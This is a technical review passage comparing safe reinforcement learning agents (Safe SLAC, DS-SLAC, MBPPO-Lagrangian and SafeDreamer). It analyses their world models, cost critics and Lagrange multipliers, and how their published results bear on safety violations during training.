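LAMBDA compresses camera images into a latent state and trains its policy on imagined rollouts. If an agent like this has fewer accidents than a model-free one, either technique could be the reason. Two agents from October 2022 each use one technique without the other. Safe SLAC, by Hogewind and colleagues, has a latent model but learns its policy from real steps replayed from a buffer, with no imagined rollouts. *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm* (Jayant and Bhatnagar, 2022) introduced MBPPO-Lagrangian, which trains its policy almost entirely on imagined rollouts but has no latent state. Its model predicts the robot's measured state directly.

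Later work often calls both agents "model-based". Huang and colleagues do so in their list of baselines, although elsewhere they class Safe SLAC as an agent that doesn't plan. They also attribute Safe SLAC's failure to reduce its cost below a certain level to an inaccurate world model. But Safe SLAC's policy never trains on predictions, so a wrong prediction can't mislead it as it can LAMBDA's. The model can harm the policy only by leaving something important out of the latent state. *Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic* (Lee, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2019) introduced SLAC, which Safe SLAC extends, and describes it as fully model-free because its policy doesn't train on predictions.

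### A latent state in two parts

Safe SLAC takes over SLAC's latent model and adds a cost head. The latent state $z_t$ has two parts, $z^1_t$ and $z^2_t$ (the superscripts are labels, not powers):

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{first part, before the image:} \quad & z^1_{t+1} \sim p(z^1_{t+1} \mid z^2_t, a_t) \\
\text{first part, after the image:} \quad & z^1_{t+1} \sim q(z^1_{t+1} \mid o_{t+1}, z^2_t, a_t) \\
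\text{second part:} \quad & z^2_{t+1} \sim p(z^2_{t+1} \mid z^1_{t+1}, z^2_t, a_t) \\
\text{prediction heads:} \quad & p(o_t \mid z_t), \quad p(r_t \mid z_t, a_t, z_{t+1}), \quad p(c_t \mid z_t, a_t, z_{t+1})
\end{aligned}$$

In the original SLAC, the first part has 32 numbers and the second has 256. A new image directly affects only the first part. The second part combines the first with its own previous value and carries the result to the next step. Drawing the latent state in two stages lets the model represent more complicated distributions than a single normal draw. It also simplifies training, because only the first part needs a separate posterior, so the Kullback–Leibler term covers 32 numbers instead of 288.

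Unlike the RSSM, this model has no deterministic path. PlaNet needed one to plan well, but in SLAC's ablations a fully stochastic model slightly outperformed a partly deterministic one. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because PlaNet predicts many steps ahead without seeing an image, while SLAC receives a new image at every step, which corrects the latent state before errors build up. A model used only as a representation therefore doesn't need to be very accurate at long-range prediction.

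Safe SLAC's cost head outputs a Bernoulli distribution with probability $p_t$ that the step is unsafe. Its loss is $-c_t \ln p_t - (1 - c_t) \ln (1 - p_t)$. If the head gives a probability of 0.1 and the robot then hits a vase, the loss is about 2.3, and if nothing happens, it is about 0.1. The head is there to shape the latent state, and the policy never trains on its probabilities. The latent state has to contain information about nearby hazards for the head to predict costs well. Without the head, the model might neglect a hazard that covers only a few pixels, since reconstructing those pixels badly hardly affects the image loss.

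The latent model also has to be trained on some data before the policy can use it. Lee and colleagues first train the model on data from random actions, and they found that SLAC learned more slowly with little or no pretraining. *Distributional Safety Critic for Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic*, by Miranda and Bernardino, describes DS-SLAC, a follow-up to Safe SLAC that uses the same latent model and starts with 60,000 random steps. That is 60 episodes, or 6 percent of a million-step run, in which nothing restrains the robot. This is a drawback if the aim is to reduce violations during training, and a better representation learner wouldn't remove it unless the pretraining data came from somewhere else.

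### Critics that learn from replayed steps

SLAC builds on soft actor-critic, or SAC, a model-free algorithm that stores its experience and reuses it many times. Safe SLAC keeps SAC's reward critic and adds a cost critic, which Hogewind and colleagues call a safety critic. For each replayed step, the agent infers latent states from the stored images and moves the critic's prediction $Q_c(z_t, a_t)$ towards the target

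$$c_t + \gamma \, \bar Q_c(z_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), \qquad a_{t+1} \sim \pi,$$

where $\bar Q_c$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9, the robot entered a hazard on this step, and the critic predicts a further cost of 2 from the next state. The target is then 2.8. The cost of 1 really happened, and both latent states come from real images. Only the next action is hypothetical, since the current policy chooses it and the robot may have done something else at the time.

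LAMBDA's imagined rollouts let it practise approaching a hazard from directions the robot has never tried. Safe SLAC can estimate the cost of an untried action only if its critic generalises correctly from similar actions the robot has tried. But Safe SLAC doesn't accumulate prediction errors over a long rollout.

The policy minimises the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, \alpha \ln \pi(a \mid \cdot) - Q_r(z, a) + \lambda \, Q_c(z, a) \,\big],$$

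where $Q_r$ is the reward critic and the dot stands for the policy's input. The last two terms are the usual Lagrangian trade-off, with critics in place of measured returns. The first term, with weight $\alpha$, favours randomness so that the agent keeps exploring, which is useful for learning but not harmless next to a hazard.

Lee and colleagues gave SLAC's policy past images and actions as input, rather than the latent state. A latent state is one random sample from the model's distribution over possible situations. If a gremlin could be on the left or the right, one sample might put it on the left, and a policy given only this sample could confidently turn right. In their ablations, giving the critic the history instead of the latent state generally made performance much worse, but which of the two the policy received made little difference. However, those tasks had no safety costs, so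 overconfidence did little harm. Miranda and Bernardino, by contrast, give the latent state to the policy.

### A multiplier that follows real episodes

Safe SLAC doesn't use its cost critic to update the multiplier. It applies the usual update rule to the total cost of real episodes under the current policy. (The formula that Hogewind and colleagues print would only ever lower the multiplier, but their text makes the intended direction clear.)

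They abandoned the critic's estimate because it made training unstable. When Miranda and Bernardino updated DS-SLAC's multiplier from replayed data, learning also became highly unstable, and the agent often ended up with an unsafe policy. The only fix they found was to use fresh episodes, as Safe SLAC does.

There are at least two plausible reasons for this. The states in the replay buffer come from older policies, so the critic's average prediction over them isn't the cost of an episode under the current policy. The critic is also still learning. If its estimates are too low, the multiplier falls and the policy takes more risks, and the critic then has to learn the costs of the changed policy. The cost of a real episode has neither problem, and since it is an undiscounted sum, the agent can compare it directly with the limit of 25. But the agent gets this number only once per thousand steps.

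The multiplier follows fresh data, but the penalty in the policy loss still depends on a critic trained on old data. Miranda and Bernardino suggest that this mismatch makes the critic overestimate cost on harder tasks, so the penalty dominates and the agent stops pursuing reward. In principle the multiplier should correct this, since $\lambda$ and the penalty shrink while the robot stays well under the limit, though a small learning rate could make the correction too slow. Their results fit this explanation only partly. On DoggoGoal1, DS-SLAC stayed under its limit and earned about a tenth of LAMBDA's reward. On PointGoal2, it earned almost nothing but still slightly exceeded the limit, which an overly cautious agent shouldn't do.

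### Safe SLAC on the six tasks

Hogewind and colleagues tested Safe SLAC on the SG6 tasks from camera images, with LAMBDA's cost limit of 25. It earned more reward than LAMBDA on several of the tasks, but they published the results only as curves, so the size of the lead is hard to state exactly. Safe SLAC trained in about 23 percent less time than LAMBDA, as expected, since it doesn't generate rollouts in five sampled models.

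Higher reward within the same cost limit doesn't imply fewer accidents. Safe SLAC's multiplier pushes the average real cost towards the limit of 25, while LAMBDA's pessimism tends to leave part of the budget unused. If the extra reward comes from using the whole budget, Safe SLAC gets it by taking more unsafe steps. The abstract of the Safe SLAC paper claims competitive performance in computation, final reward and meeting the constraints, but makes no such claim about violations during training.

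SLAC's design may have contributed to Safe SLAC's failure on PointPush1, where the box blocks the view. Lee and colleagues train on sequences of only eight steps, so training does little to teach the model to remember a hazard that disappeared from view earlier. That can't be the whole explanation, because LAMBDA has a deterministic memory path and failed on the same task.

On DoggoGoal1, Safe SLAC learned to walk to its goals but exceeded the cost limit. When Hogewind and colleagues tripled the multiplier's learning rate, the cost fell to the limit. This makes sense because a multiplier that rises too slowly can still be too low when training ends. But someone training a real robot would have found the right learning rate only after a full training run that exceeded the limit.

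It is also unclear which value they tripled. The text gives the multiplier's learning rate as $2 \times 10^{-6}$, while the hyperparameter table gives $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Suppose the agent makes one plain gradient update per episode and its episodes have an average cost of 75, which is 50 over the limit. After a thousand episodes, the multiplier would rise by 0.1 with the lower rate and by 10 with the higher one. An increase of 0.1 might barely affect the policy, while an increase of 10 could easily dominate it. More frequent updates or a different optimiser would change both totals, so anyone reproducing the agent should check the code.

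DS-SLAC gives some idea of how far the approach depends on the task. Its cost critic predicts a whole distribution of future costs instead of just the mean. Miranda and Bernardino compared it with published results for LAMBDA, in units where 1 is the reward of unconstrained PPO after the same short training:

| Normalised reward | DS-SLAC | LAMBDA |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.56 | 1.28 |
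| DoggoGoal1 | 0.58 | 5.40 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

They conclude from the published curves that Safe SLAC also does much better than DS-SLAC on the two harder tasks. The two agents share a latent model, so DS-SLAC's poor results on those tasks probably come from its changed critic.

### PPO inside an ensemble

MBPPO-Lagrangian builds on PPO-Lagrangian. PPO needs experience from its current policy, so the robot has to collect new data after each round of updates. Jayant and Bhatnagar generate most of this data with a learned model instead.

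The model is an ensemble of eight neural networks, each starting from different random weights. Given the current state and action, each network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for every component of the next state, and its loss for one component is

$$\frac{(s_{t+1} - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma^2.$$

If a prediction is off by 2, the loss is 4 for a network that output a variance of 1 and about 2.4 for one that output a variance of 4. The networks therefore learn to output high variance where the outcome is inherently hard to predict. Disagreement between networks, as between LAMBDA's five models, indicates a lack of data.

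At each step of a rollout, the agent picks one of the networks at random. If a policy exploits an error in one network, the next step will likely use a different network, where the exploit doesn't work. This protects against errors specific to one network, but the policy still trains on a mixture of the predictions, whereas a pessimistic method would use the one with the highest cost.

The published algorithm trains the ensemble only to predict the next state and lists no learned cost model. It appears to calculate costs by applying the task's cost function to predicted states. If so, MBPPO-Lagrangian has a large advantage over the camera agents, because it only has to predict where the robot will be and doesn't need to experience accidents to learn which states are unsafe.

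Training alternates between the real environment and the model:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and record the transitions.
2. Train the eight networks on these data.
3. Generate imagined rollouts of 80 steps from the starting positions of episodes.
4. Update the multiplier from the imagined cost, then update the policy and the critics with PPO.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops improving in enough of the models, then return to step 1.

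The first pass through step 4 mixes in 5 percent real data. After that, the policy learns only from imagined data until the next round of real steps.

### When to stop trusting the model

An agent that trains too long in a fixed model eventually learns to exploit its errors. Jayant and Bhatnagar guard against this with a performance ratio, which they take from earlier work on ensembles. After each update, the agent tests the new and old policies in every model $\theta_i$ and computes the fraction in which the predicted reward went up:

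$$\text{PR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, J(\pi_{\text{new}}, \theta_i) > J(\pi_{\text{old}}, \theta_i) \,\big].$$

MBPPO-Lagrangian uses the six networks with the lowest validation error and continues training on imagined data as long as an update helps in more than 66 percent of them, meaning at least four. If an update helps in only three, the apparent improvement may well come from an error those three share, so the agent collects more real data.

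The rule depends only on reward. Suppose the multiplier has risen and an update teaches the robot to drive around a group of hazards instead of through it. The detour takes longer, so reward falls in all six models and the ratio is zero. The agent then stops training in the model and takes more real steps, even though the update did what it should. An update that gains reward by cutting through the hazards passes the test, and then only the multiplier discourages the policy from taking that route. A second ratio for cost would have been a natural addition.

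### A limit of 18 becomes 0.36

Jayant and Bhatnagar shortened the episodes to 750 steps and set the cost limit at 18, roughly in proportion to the usual 25 for 1,000 steps. An 80-step rollout covers only about a tenth of an episode, so its cost is almost certain to be below 18 even for a reckless policy. The agent therefore multiplies the limit by a factor $\beta$ when it updates the multiplier. (The $\beta$ here is not a learning rate. The update rule in the paper also has a sign error, and would lower the multiplier when the cost is too high.)

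Jayant and Bhatnagar set $\beta$ to 0.02, which gives a limit of 0.36 per rollout. This is much stricter than the obvious choice of 80/750, or about 0.107, which they found still led to violations. They attribute those violations to errors in the model.

Discounting could account for some of these violations. The algorithm discounts the imagined costs with $\gamma = 0.99$. For a policy that incurs costs at a steady rate, this makes the 80 steps count as only about 55. The following figures assume a steady rate and a perfect model:

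| $\beta$ | Limit per rollout | Real cost allowed per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.107 | 1.92 | 26 |
| 0.073 | 1.31 | 18 |
| 0.02 | 0.36 | 5 |

So the proportional limit would have been too loose even without any model error. The rollouts also start where episodes start, and if the robot starts away from the hazards, unsafe steps are less frequent in the first 80 steps than in the rest of the episode. With $\beta = 0.02$, the agent aims for about 5 unsafe steps per episode when 18 are allowed, which leaves a wide margin for errors.

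In tests, lower values of $\beta$ reduced both cost and reward. Nobody can calculate the right value in advance, so choosing it takes trial runs, and the violations in those runs don't appear in the final comparison.

### Sixty percent fewer violations

Jayant and Bhatnagar tested MBPPO-Lagrangian on versions of PointGoal and CarGoal with 15 hazards instead of 10. They also replaced the usual lidar readings with a state description that is easier to predict. Over eight random seeds, MBPPO-Lagrangian reached PPO-Lagrangian's final reward in 450,000 real steps, while PPO-Lagrangian needed around 2 million. Both agents met the cost limit by the end.

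MBPPO-Lagrangian, the agent with a model, took about 60 percent fewer unsafe steps in total before convergence than PPO-Lagrangian. This is direct evidence about violations during training.

MBPPO-Lagrangian committed fewer violations because it trained for fewer steps. It committed 40 percent as many violations as PPO-Lagrangian in about 23 percent as many steps, so its rate per step was roughly 1.8 times as high. (Jayant and Bhatnagar more cautiously put the reduction in steps at a factor of 3 to 4, which would make the rate 1.2 to 1.6 times as high.) These rates don't show which agent is safer with equal experience, because PPO-Lagrangian's average includes a long stretch after it had largely learned to avoid hazards. Its rate may have been much higher in its first 450,000 steps.

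MBPPO-Lagrangian probably also exceeded its limit of 18 unsafe steps per episode during training. If PPO-Lagrangian averaged exactly 18 per episode over 2 million steps, it took 48,000 unsafe steps in total. MBPPO-Lagrangian took 40 percent as many, which would be 19,200, or 32 per episode. The true figures are likely higher, since PPO-Lagrangian usually starts above the limit.

An earlier agent shows the same pattern. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) reported that their agent matched the performance of model-free methods on simulated walking and running tasks with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and satisfied the constraints about as well. If an agent violates constraints at the same rate per step but trains for a tenth as many steps, it commits about a tenth as many violations during training.

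MBPPO-Lagrangian saves real steps but takes a lot of computation. It needed nearly 6 hours for its 450,000 steps, while PPO-Lagrangian converged in about 14 minutes, helped by eight processors collecting data in parallel. The extra computation isn't worthwhile in a simulator but could be well worth it with a physical robot.

MBPPO-Lagrangian also depends on a good enough model. On DoggoGoal1, it ended with a reward of −0.69, against 1.63 for PPO-Lagrangian and 21.3 for unconstrained PPO. Jayant and Bhatnagar attribute this partly to the agent collecting less varied data when it avoids hazards. They found that the ensemble's validation error fell more slowly with a constraint than without one, even on PointGoal1.

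### Representation, replay or imagination

The two agents can't be compared directly. They ran on different versions of the tasks, with different inputs, episode lengths and cost limits, and Huang and colleagues later retrained both with a much stricter limit. It is more useful to ask how each differs from its closest relatives:

| | Input | Policy learns from | Multiplier follows |
|---|---|---|---|
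| PPO-Lagrangian | Lidar | New real steps | Real episodes |
| Safe SLAC | Camera | Replayed real steps | Real episodes |
| LAMBDA | Camera | Imagined steps | Highest imagined cost |
| MBPPO-Lagrangian | Modified state | Mostly imagined steps | Average imagined cost |

Comparing MBPPO-Lagrangian with PPO-Lagrangian best isolates the effect of imagination, because both use PPO and a multiplier and differ mainly in MBPPO-Lagrangian's use of imagined experience. The 60 percent reduction is decent evidence that imagination can reduce violations when the state is simple and easy to predict. However, only MBPPO-Lagrangian trained with a limit tightened by the factor $\beta$, and a stricter limit would presumably reduce a model-free agent's violations too.

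The Lagrange multiplier seems to matter less. Jayant and Bhatnagar also tested safe-LOOP, which uses an ensemble of the same size as MBPPO-Lagrangian's but plans online and has no multiplier. It had a similar number of violations before convergence, although it earned less reward and took about 51 hours to run. Both agents use a learned model and have a short training period.

Safe SLAC differs from PPO-Lagrangian both in using a latent state and in replaying old data many times, and the replay alone could explain much of its efficiency. On image-based control tasks, Lee and colleagues found SLAC only comparable to or slightly better than DrQ, which combines SAC with randomly altered training images and has no latent dynamics model. In ablations that changed only the model and kept the learning algorithm fixed, a model that linked successive images did better than one that encoded each image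 separately. The latent state evidently helps an agent earn reward, but these tasks had no hazards or safety costs, so the experiments can't show whether it also prevents accidents.

The closest available test of adding imagination to a latent state is the comparison between Safe SLAC and LAMBDA. The two reached broadly similar results on the same six tasks after equally short training, so imagined rollouts don't appear to be necessary for learning a good final policy from images. But LAMBDA also adds pessimism and uses a different latent model and multiplier rule, and any of these differences could have hidden a benefit or harm from the rollouts. In 2019, Lee and colleagues suggested using SLAC's own model to generate synthetic training data. Running Safe SLAC with and without such data, and counting the unsafe steps in both runs, would isolate the effect of imagination.

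## SafeDreamer: a policy trained in imagination

Safe SLAC roughly matched LAMBDA's final results without any imagined rollouts, so training on them doesn't automatically make an agent safer. They can help only if the world model predicts accidents well. SafeDreamer, which Huang and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2024, uses a newer world model than Safe SLAC or LAMBDA. Two of its three versions search for actions online. The third, BSRP-Lag (background safety-reward planning with a Lagrangian), trains a policy on imagined rollouts and then acts without search, as LAMBDA does.

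Unlike LAMBDA, which samples five world models, BSRP-Lag uses one and makes no pessimistic adjustment to the predicted cost. Its trained policies still incur far less cost than LAMBDA's in Huang and colleagues' tests. The number of accidents BSRP-Lag has during training is much harder to determine.

### Discrete latents

SafeDreamer's world model comes from DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) designed to learn very different tasks with one set of hyperparameters. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, they report that it learned over 150 tasks this way and was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data.

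DreamerV3 keeps the recurrent state-space model but makes the stochastic latent $z_t$ discrete. In SafeDreamer, $z_t$ consists of 48 variables, each of which takes one of 48 values. Discrete latents suit situations with a few distinct possibilities. If a gremlin is either on the left or on the right, the model can split the probability between two options. A single normal distribution would have to cover both places and the empty gap between them.

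Discrete choices make training difficult because a tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves the chosen option the same, so the gradient is zero. DreamerV3 avoids this with straight-through gradients. If the model gives an option a probability of 0.7 and then draws it, the rest of the network receives a 1, but the gradient calculation treats that 1 as if it were the probability. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but usable.

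The model also has to learn latents that are predictable and informative. A latent state that leaves out a vase is easier to predict than one that includes it, but useless for avoiding the vase. SafeDreamer therefore gives a weight of 0.5 to the term that trains the prior to match the posterior, and only 0.1 to the term that makes the posterior easier to predict. DreamerV3 also stops minimizing either term once it falls below a small threshold, so training can concentrate on the prediction heads.

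To show what the model had learned, Huang and colleagues gave it 25 camera frames and had it predict the next 45 from the robot's actions alone. In one Push task, it predicted crates that had not yet come into view. The input frames didn't show where these crates were, so their predicted positions were only plausible ones based on earlier layouts. A policy trained on such predictions can learn that crates tend to appear, but not where the next one will be.

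### A cost critic that can underestimate rare accidents

Most states lead to little or no future cost and a few lead to a lot, so SafeDreamer's cost critic would have trouble learning the discounted sum by ordinary regression. SafeDreamer uses two techniques from DreamerV3 to deal with this. The first compresses large values with the symlog function:

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) \ln(|x| + 1).$$

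The second turns regression into classification. DreamerV3 divides the range from −20 to 20 on the symlog scale into 255 equally spaced values, and the critic outputs a probability for each. A two-hot target splits its weight between the two values closest to the correct answer. For example, a cost return of 3 has a symlog of about 1.386. The nearest values correspond to cost returns of 2.53 and 3.13, so the target gives them weights of about 0.2 and 0.8.

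SafeDreamer produces a single prediction by averaging the values on the symlog scale and then converting the average back to a cost. This works well if the critic is nearly certain, but it underestimates the average cost when a large cost is possible but unlikely. Suppose that a state leads to no cost nine times in ten and to a cost of 20 one time in ten. The expected cost is 2. The average on the symlog scale is $0.1 \times \ln 21 \approx 0.30$, which converts back to a cost of 0.36. If the cost limit were 2, this state would be right at the limit but would appear to be well below it.

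Hafner and colleagues removed this bias in a 2024 revision of the DreamerV3 paper by having the critic average the converted values directly, which would correctly give 2. Huang and colleagues describe the earlier rule. The bias is probably small once the policy is nearly safe, because symlog barely changes values close to zero. It matters more early in training, when large costs are still common, and makes the agent less careful than it should be.

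### How the gradient reaches the policy

The agent begins with data from a random policy, which it uses to train the world model. It then starts imagined rollouts from replayed real states and lets the policy act for 15 steps in each. From the predicted rewards and costs, it computes the TD($\lambda$) returns $R^{\kappa}$ and $C^{\kappa}$, with the mixing weight $\kappa$ at 0.95. With brackets added to match Huang and colleagues' description, the loss for the policy is

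$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \operatorname{sg}\big(R^{\kappa}(s_t)\big) + \eta \, \mathrm{H}\big[\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big] - \Psi\big(\operatorname{sg}(C^{\kappa}(s_t)), \lambda_k, \mu_k\big) \Big].$$

The entropy $\mathrm{H}$ measures how random the policy is, $\eta$ is a small weight that encourages exploration, and $\Psi$ is the same augmented Lagrangian penalty that LAMBDA uses. The stop-gradient operator $\operatorname{sg}$ treats a value as a constant when computing derivatives.

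Taken literally, this loss can't train the policy to do the task. Both returns are constants, so their derivatives with respect to the policy parameters $\theta$ are zero. Only the entropy term contributes a gradient, so minimising the loss would make the robot's actions more random regardless of goals or vases.

The surrounding text shows what the formula should mean. Huang and colleagues write that they update the policy by stochastic backpropagation, and that the stop-gradient applies to the "world models and critics". The natural reading is that an update leaves the weights of these networks unchanged, while the gradient still passes through them to the policy's actions. The first version of the DreamerV3 paper has the same notation around the reward return, and Hafner and colleagues also specify stochastic backpropagation for continuous actions there. SafeDreamer's code builds on DreamerV3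 and its robots have continuous actions, so the gradient in practice is almost certainly

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ R^{\kappa}(s_t) + \eta \, \mathrm{H}\big[\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big] - \Psi\big(C^{\kappa}(s_t), \lambda_k, \mu_k\big) \Big],$$

with the world model and critics held fixed. The policy then learns as LAMBDA's does, by backpropagation through the model.

This method needs a cost head with a useful slope. The real cost of entering a hazard jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge, so moving the robot by a millimetre almost never changes it. The learned cost head replaces the jump with a smooth rise, and the policy uses the slope of that rise to learn which way to move. The policy therefore depends on the slope as well as the predicted cost, and the slope can point the wrong way even when the predicted cost is roughly right.

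The alternative to differentiating through the model is the Reinforce estimator, which makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), the paper that introduced DreamerV2, reports that backpropagation through the model worked substantially better for continuous control, while Reinforce worked substantially better for Atari games. The 2024 revision of DreamerV3 uses Reinforce for all actions. Its loss multiplies the return by the log-probability of the action, so a stop-gradient on the return is correct. Rebuilding SafeDreamer on current DreamerV3 code would therefore give a different learning rule from the one Huang and colleagues describe.

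### A multiplier that starts near zero

BSRP-Lag starts its Lagrange multiplier at 0.01 and updates it from imagined cost. At first, one unit of predicted cost therefore counts about a hundredth as much as one unit of reward, unless the quadratic part of the penalty adds to that weight. How soon this changes depends on the penalty coefficient $\mu$, which is also the multiplier's step size, but the published settings for $\mu$ are ambiguous.

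The hyperparameter table appears to give $\mu$ a starting value of $10^{-6}$ and a growth factor of $1 + 5 \times 10^{-9}$ per update, though the printed exponents lack the base 10. But the update formula, $\mu_k = \max(\mu_{k-1}(1 + \nu), 1)$, would raise $\mu$ to 1 at the first update and make the starting value pointless. The table makes more sense if 1 is a ceiling, in which case $\mu$ would grow by only half a percent over a million updates.

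The two readings give very different agents. Suppose the predicted cost is 10 above the limit. With $\mu = 1$, the multiplier jumps from 0.01 to about 10 in one update. With $\mu = 10^{-6}$, it needs about 99,000 updates to reach 1. SafeDreamer makes roughly one update for every two steps of experience, so this would take about 200,000 simulator steps. If a "step" means one decision by the agent, which lasts four simulator steps, it would take about 800,000. On this reading, the constraint would be weak for a considerable part of a 2-million-step run, although a multiplier well below 1 may be enough to make the robot careful.

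### Final cost on five camera tasks

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on five camera-based tasks from Safety-Gymnasium: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointPush1, PointButton1 and RacecarGoal1. They trained each agent in five runs of 2 million steps, then measured reward and cost over ten test episodes. Across the five tasks, after normalisation, SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag variant earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, with 94.3 percent lower cost. If LAMBDA averaged 20 unsafe steps per episode, a reduction of this size would bring the average down to about one.

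On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched the reward of unconstrained DreamerV3 with almost no safety cost, so the low cost doesn't come from standing still. LAMBDA and Safe SLAC had learned very little on PointPush1 in the older Safety Gym because the box blocked the camera's view. In Safety-Gymnasium, the robot can wedge its front into a gap in the box and push it quickly. BSRP-Lag learned this technique, but SafeDreamer's online planners had difficulty with it.

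All of these results are for the trained policy. Huang and colleagues claim to be the first to achieve nearly zero cost "in final performance" from camera input on this benchmark. A short unsafe period at the start could still account for most of the unsafe steps taken during training. Over 2 million steps, or 2,000 episodes, an agent that always averaged 2 unsafe steps per episode would take 4,000 in total. If it averaged 50 in just the first 100 episodes, it would take 5,000 in those episodes.

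Huang and colleagues list cost rate among their metrics, but the 94.3 percent refers to evaluation cost. They summarise the learning curves by saying that SafeDreamer behaves safely from the beginning of training, which allows extensive safe exploration. This is encouraging, but their summary gives no total training cost to compare with a model-free agent's. It also fits poorly with their rule for ranking two safe agents with similar rewards, which favours the one that moves faster from "an initially unsafe policy" to an acceptable one.

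In the LAMBDA experiments, the model-free Lagrangian agents took about 29,000 unsafe steps in their first million steps on PointGoal1. If SafeDreamer fell to 2 unsafe steps per episode after half a million steps, it would take fewer in total as long as it averaged under 56 per episode until then. That seems quite achievable, though the comparison is rough because the older benchmark had slightly different robots and the model-free agents had a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The 2025 paper on SPOWL, a later agent, provides a second set of measurements from a retrained SafeDreamer.

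### Driving tasks

Huang and colleagues also tested SafeDreamer on three driving tasks. In Car-Racing, a simple racing game, its cost was 0.04, compared with 580 for DreamerV3. In FormulaOne, a more realistic racing circuit, the costs were 0.43 and 56. The third task used MetaDrive, a simulator that composes varied road scenarios, where they also compared SafeDreamer with an unconstrained agent.

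The gaps are very large mainly because DreamerV3's objective doesn't penalize cost, so the agent incurs it whenever doing so earns more reward. The results therefore show that BSRP-Lag's constraint works outside the small navigation tasks, but they don't show that SafeDreamer is safer than another constrained agent would be. Like the camera results, they also don't show how often the car behaved unsafely during training.

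### What the cost predictions depend on

In one ablation on PointGoal1, Huang and colleagues removed the loss for reconstructing the camera image. The agent then earned reward more slowly, and its cost did not fall. Without reconstruction, the model has to learn to represent hazards in its latent state mainly from the cost signal, which is zero on most steps. The camera image shows visible hazards even on steps where the robot avoids them. Huang and colleagues likewise suggest that a model that reconstructs the scene more precisely also predicts cost more accurately.

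SafeDreamer also varied the size of the stochastic latent on PointGoal2, where the scene is more crowded, and found that larger latents led to a larger drop in cost. Both ablations suggest that representation quality limits how safe the policy can become. But they don't fully explain the difference from LAMBDA, because LAMBDA also reconstructs images.

Another ablation gave unsafe steps more weight in the cost head's loss. Accidents are rare in the replay buffer, so a cost head can have a low average loss even if it predicts them badly. On PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, heavier weights seemed to help reduce the cost. Huang and colleagues think the extra weight speeds up learning by correcting the imbalance between safe and unsafe examples. They recommend tuning it for each environment.

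Another explanation is that the weight makes the agent pessimistic. Suppose the robot has an accident in a certain kind of situation with probability $p$, and each unsafe example counts $w$ times as much as a safe one. The prediction that minimises the weighted loss is then

$$\hat p = \frac{w p}{w p + 1 - p}.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $w = 10$, the cost head would predict 0.53, more than five times the true probability. The weight has no effect when $p$ is 0 or 1, so it exaggerates cost only when the outcome is uncertain. This is somewhat like LAMBDA's choice of the highest of five estimates, but it requires no extra models. LAMBDA's pessimism responds to disagreement between models and fades as data accumulate, whereas this exaggeration persists.

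### Test conditions

SafeDreamer and LAMBDA differ in several ways, including the world model they build on. LAMBDA's implementation uses the first version of Dreamer, from December 2019, and SafeDreamer uses the third, from January 2023. Some of the 94.3 percent therefore probably comes from general progress in world models rather than from SafeDreamer's handling of safety. Running LAMBDA's pessimistic objective on DreamerV3's world model would separate the two effects.

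Huang and colleagues also set the cost limit to 2 for the baselines, although LAMBDA and Safe SLAC were built for a limit of 25. A policy with a cost of 20 meets the original limit but far exceeds the new one. A good argument for the stricter limit is that an estimate off by 3 unsafe steps hardly matters at 25 but exceeds the whole limit at 2. But settings such as the multiplier's learning rate may suit one limit and not the other. The result shows that SafeDreamer works better at a limit of 2, but not which agent would do better at 25.

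Huang and colleagues also changed the action repeat, the number of simulator steps for which the robot repeats each action. They set it to 4 for the baselines, to match SafeDreamer. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because all the agents react equally slowly. It also stretches a 15-step imagined rollout to 60 simulator steps, so the baselines no longer run with the timing their designers chose.

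Action repeat also affects what the limit means. SafeDreamer discounts cost by 0.997 per decision, so a steady cost adds up to about 333 times the cost of one decision. With an action repeat of 4, an episode has 250 decisions. If the agent compares this discounted sum directly with a limit of 2, it allows about 1.5 unsafe steps per episode. With 1,000 decisions per episode, the same comparison would allow about 6.

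The robot in these tests has front and rear cameras. LAMBDA's original robot couldn't see behind itself and had to remember any hazard it had turned away from. The rear camera removes much of this difficulty for any agent that uses it, so SafeDreamer's costs are not comparable with those in the original LAMBDA experiments.

The five-task comparison includes only agents with world models. Huang and colleagues compare SafeDreamer with model-free Lagrangian agents on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, using a state vector instead of camera images. The model-free agents reduced their costs but struggled to earn much reward, and SafeDreamer did better on both. MBPPO-Lagrangian's reward stopped rising once its cost had become fairly low.

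These tasks were also easier for SafeDreamer because Huang and colleagues altered the state vector and computed the predicted cost from the reconstructed observation instead of learning it with a cost head. As with MBPPO-Lagrangian, the agent doesn't need to have accidents to learn what is unsafe. This advantage may be legitimate if a designer can write down a formula for the cost, but it makes the vector tasks weak evidence about agents that learn costs from camera images.

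Huang and colleagues have released the code and more than 80 trained models for 20 tasks. The only vector-input models among them use online planning, so they don't show how BSRP-Lag compares with model-free agents. Anyone can use the camera-input models to check the evaluation costs, but counting the violations that occurred during training requires training the policy again.

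## SafeDreamer's online planner

BSRP-Lag uses its world model only to train a policy, which then acts without looking ahead. SafeDreamer's other two versions, OSRP (online safety-reward planning) and OSRP-Lag, also use the model to plan before each action. They simulate several hundred short futures, discard the ones that look dangerous, and act on the best remaining one.

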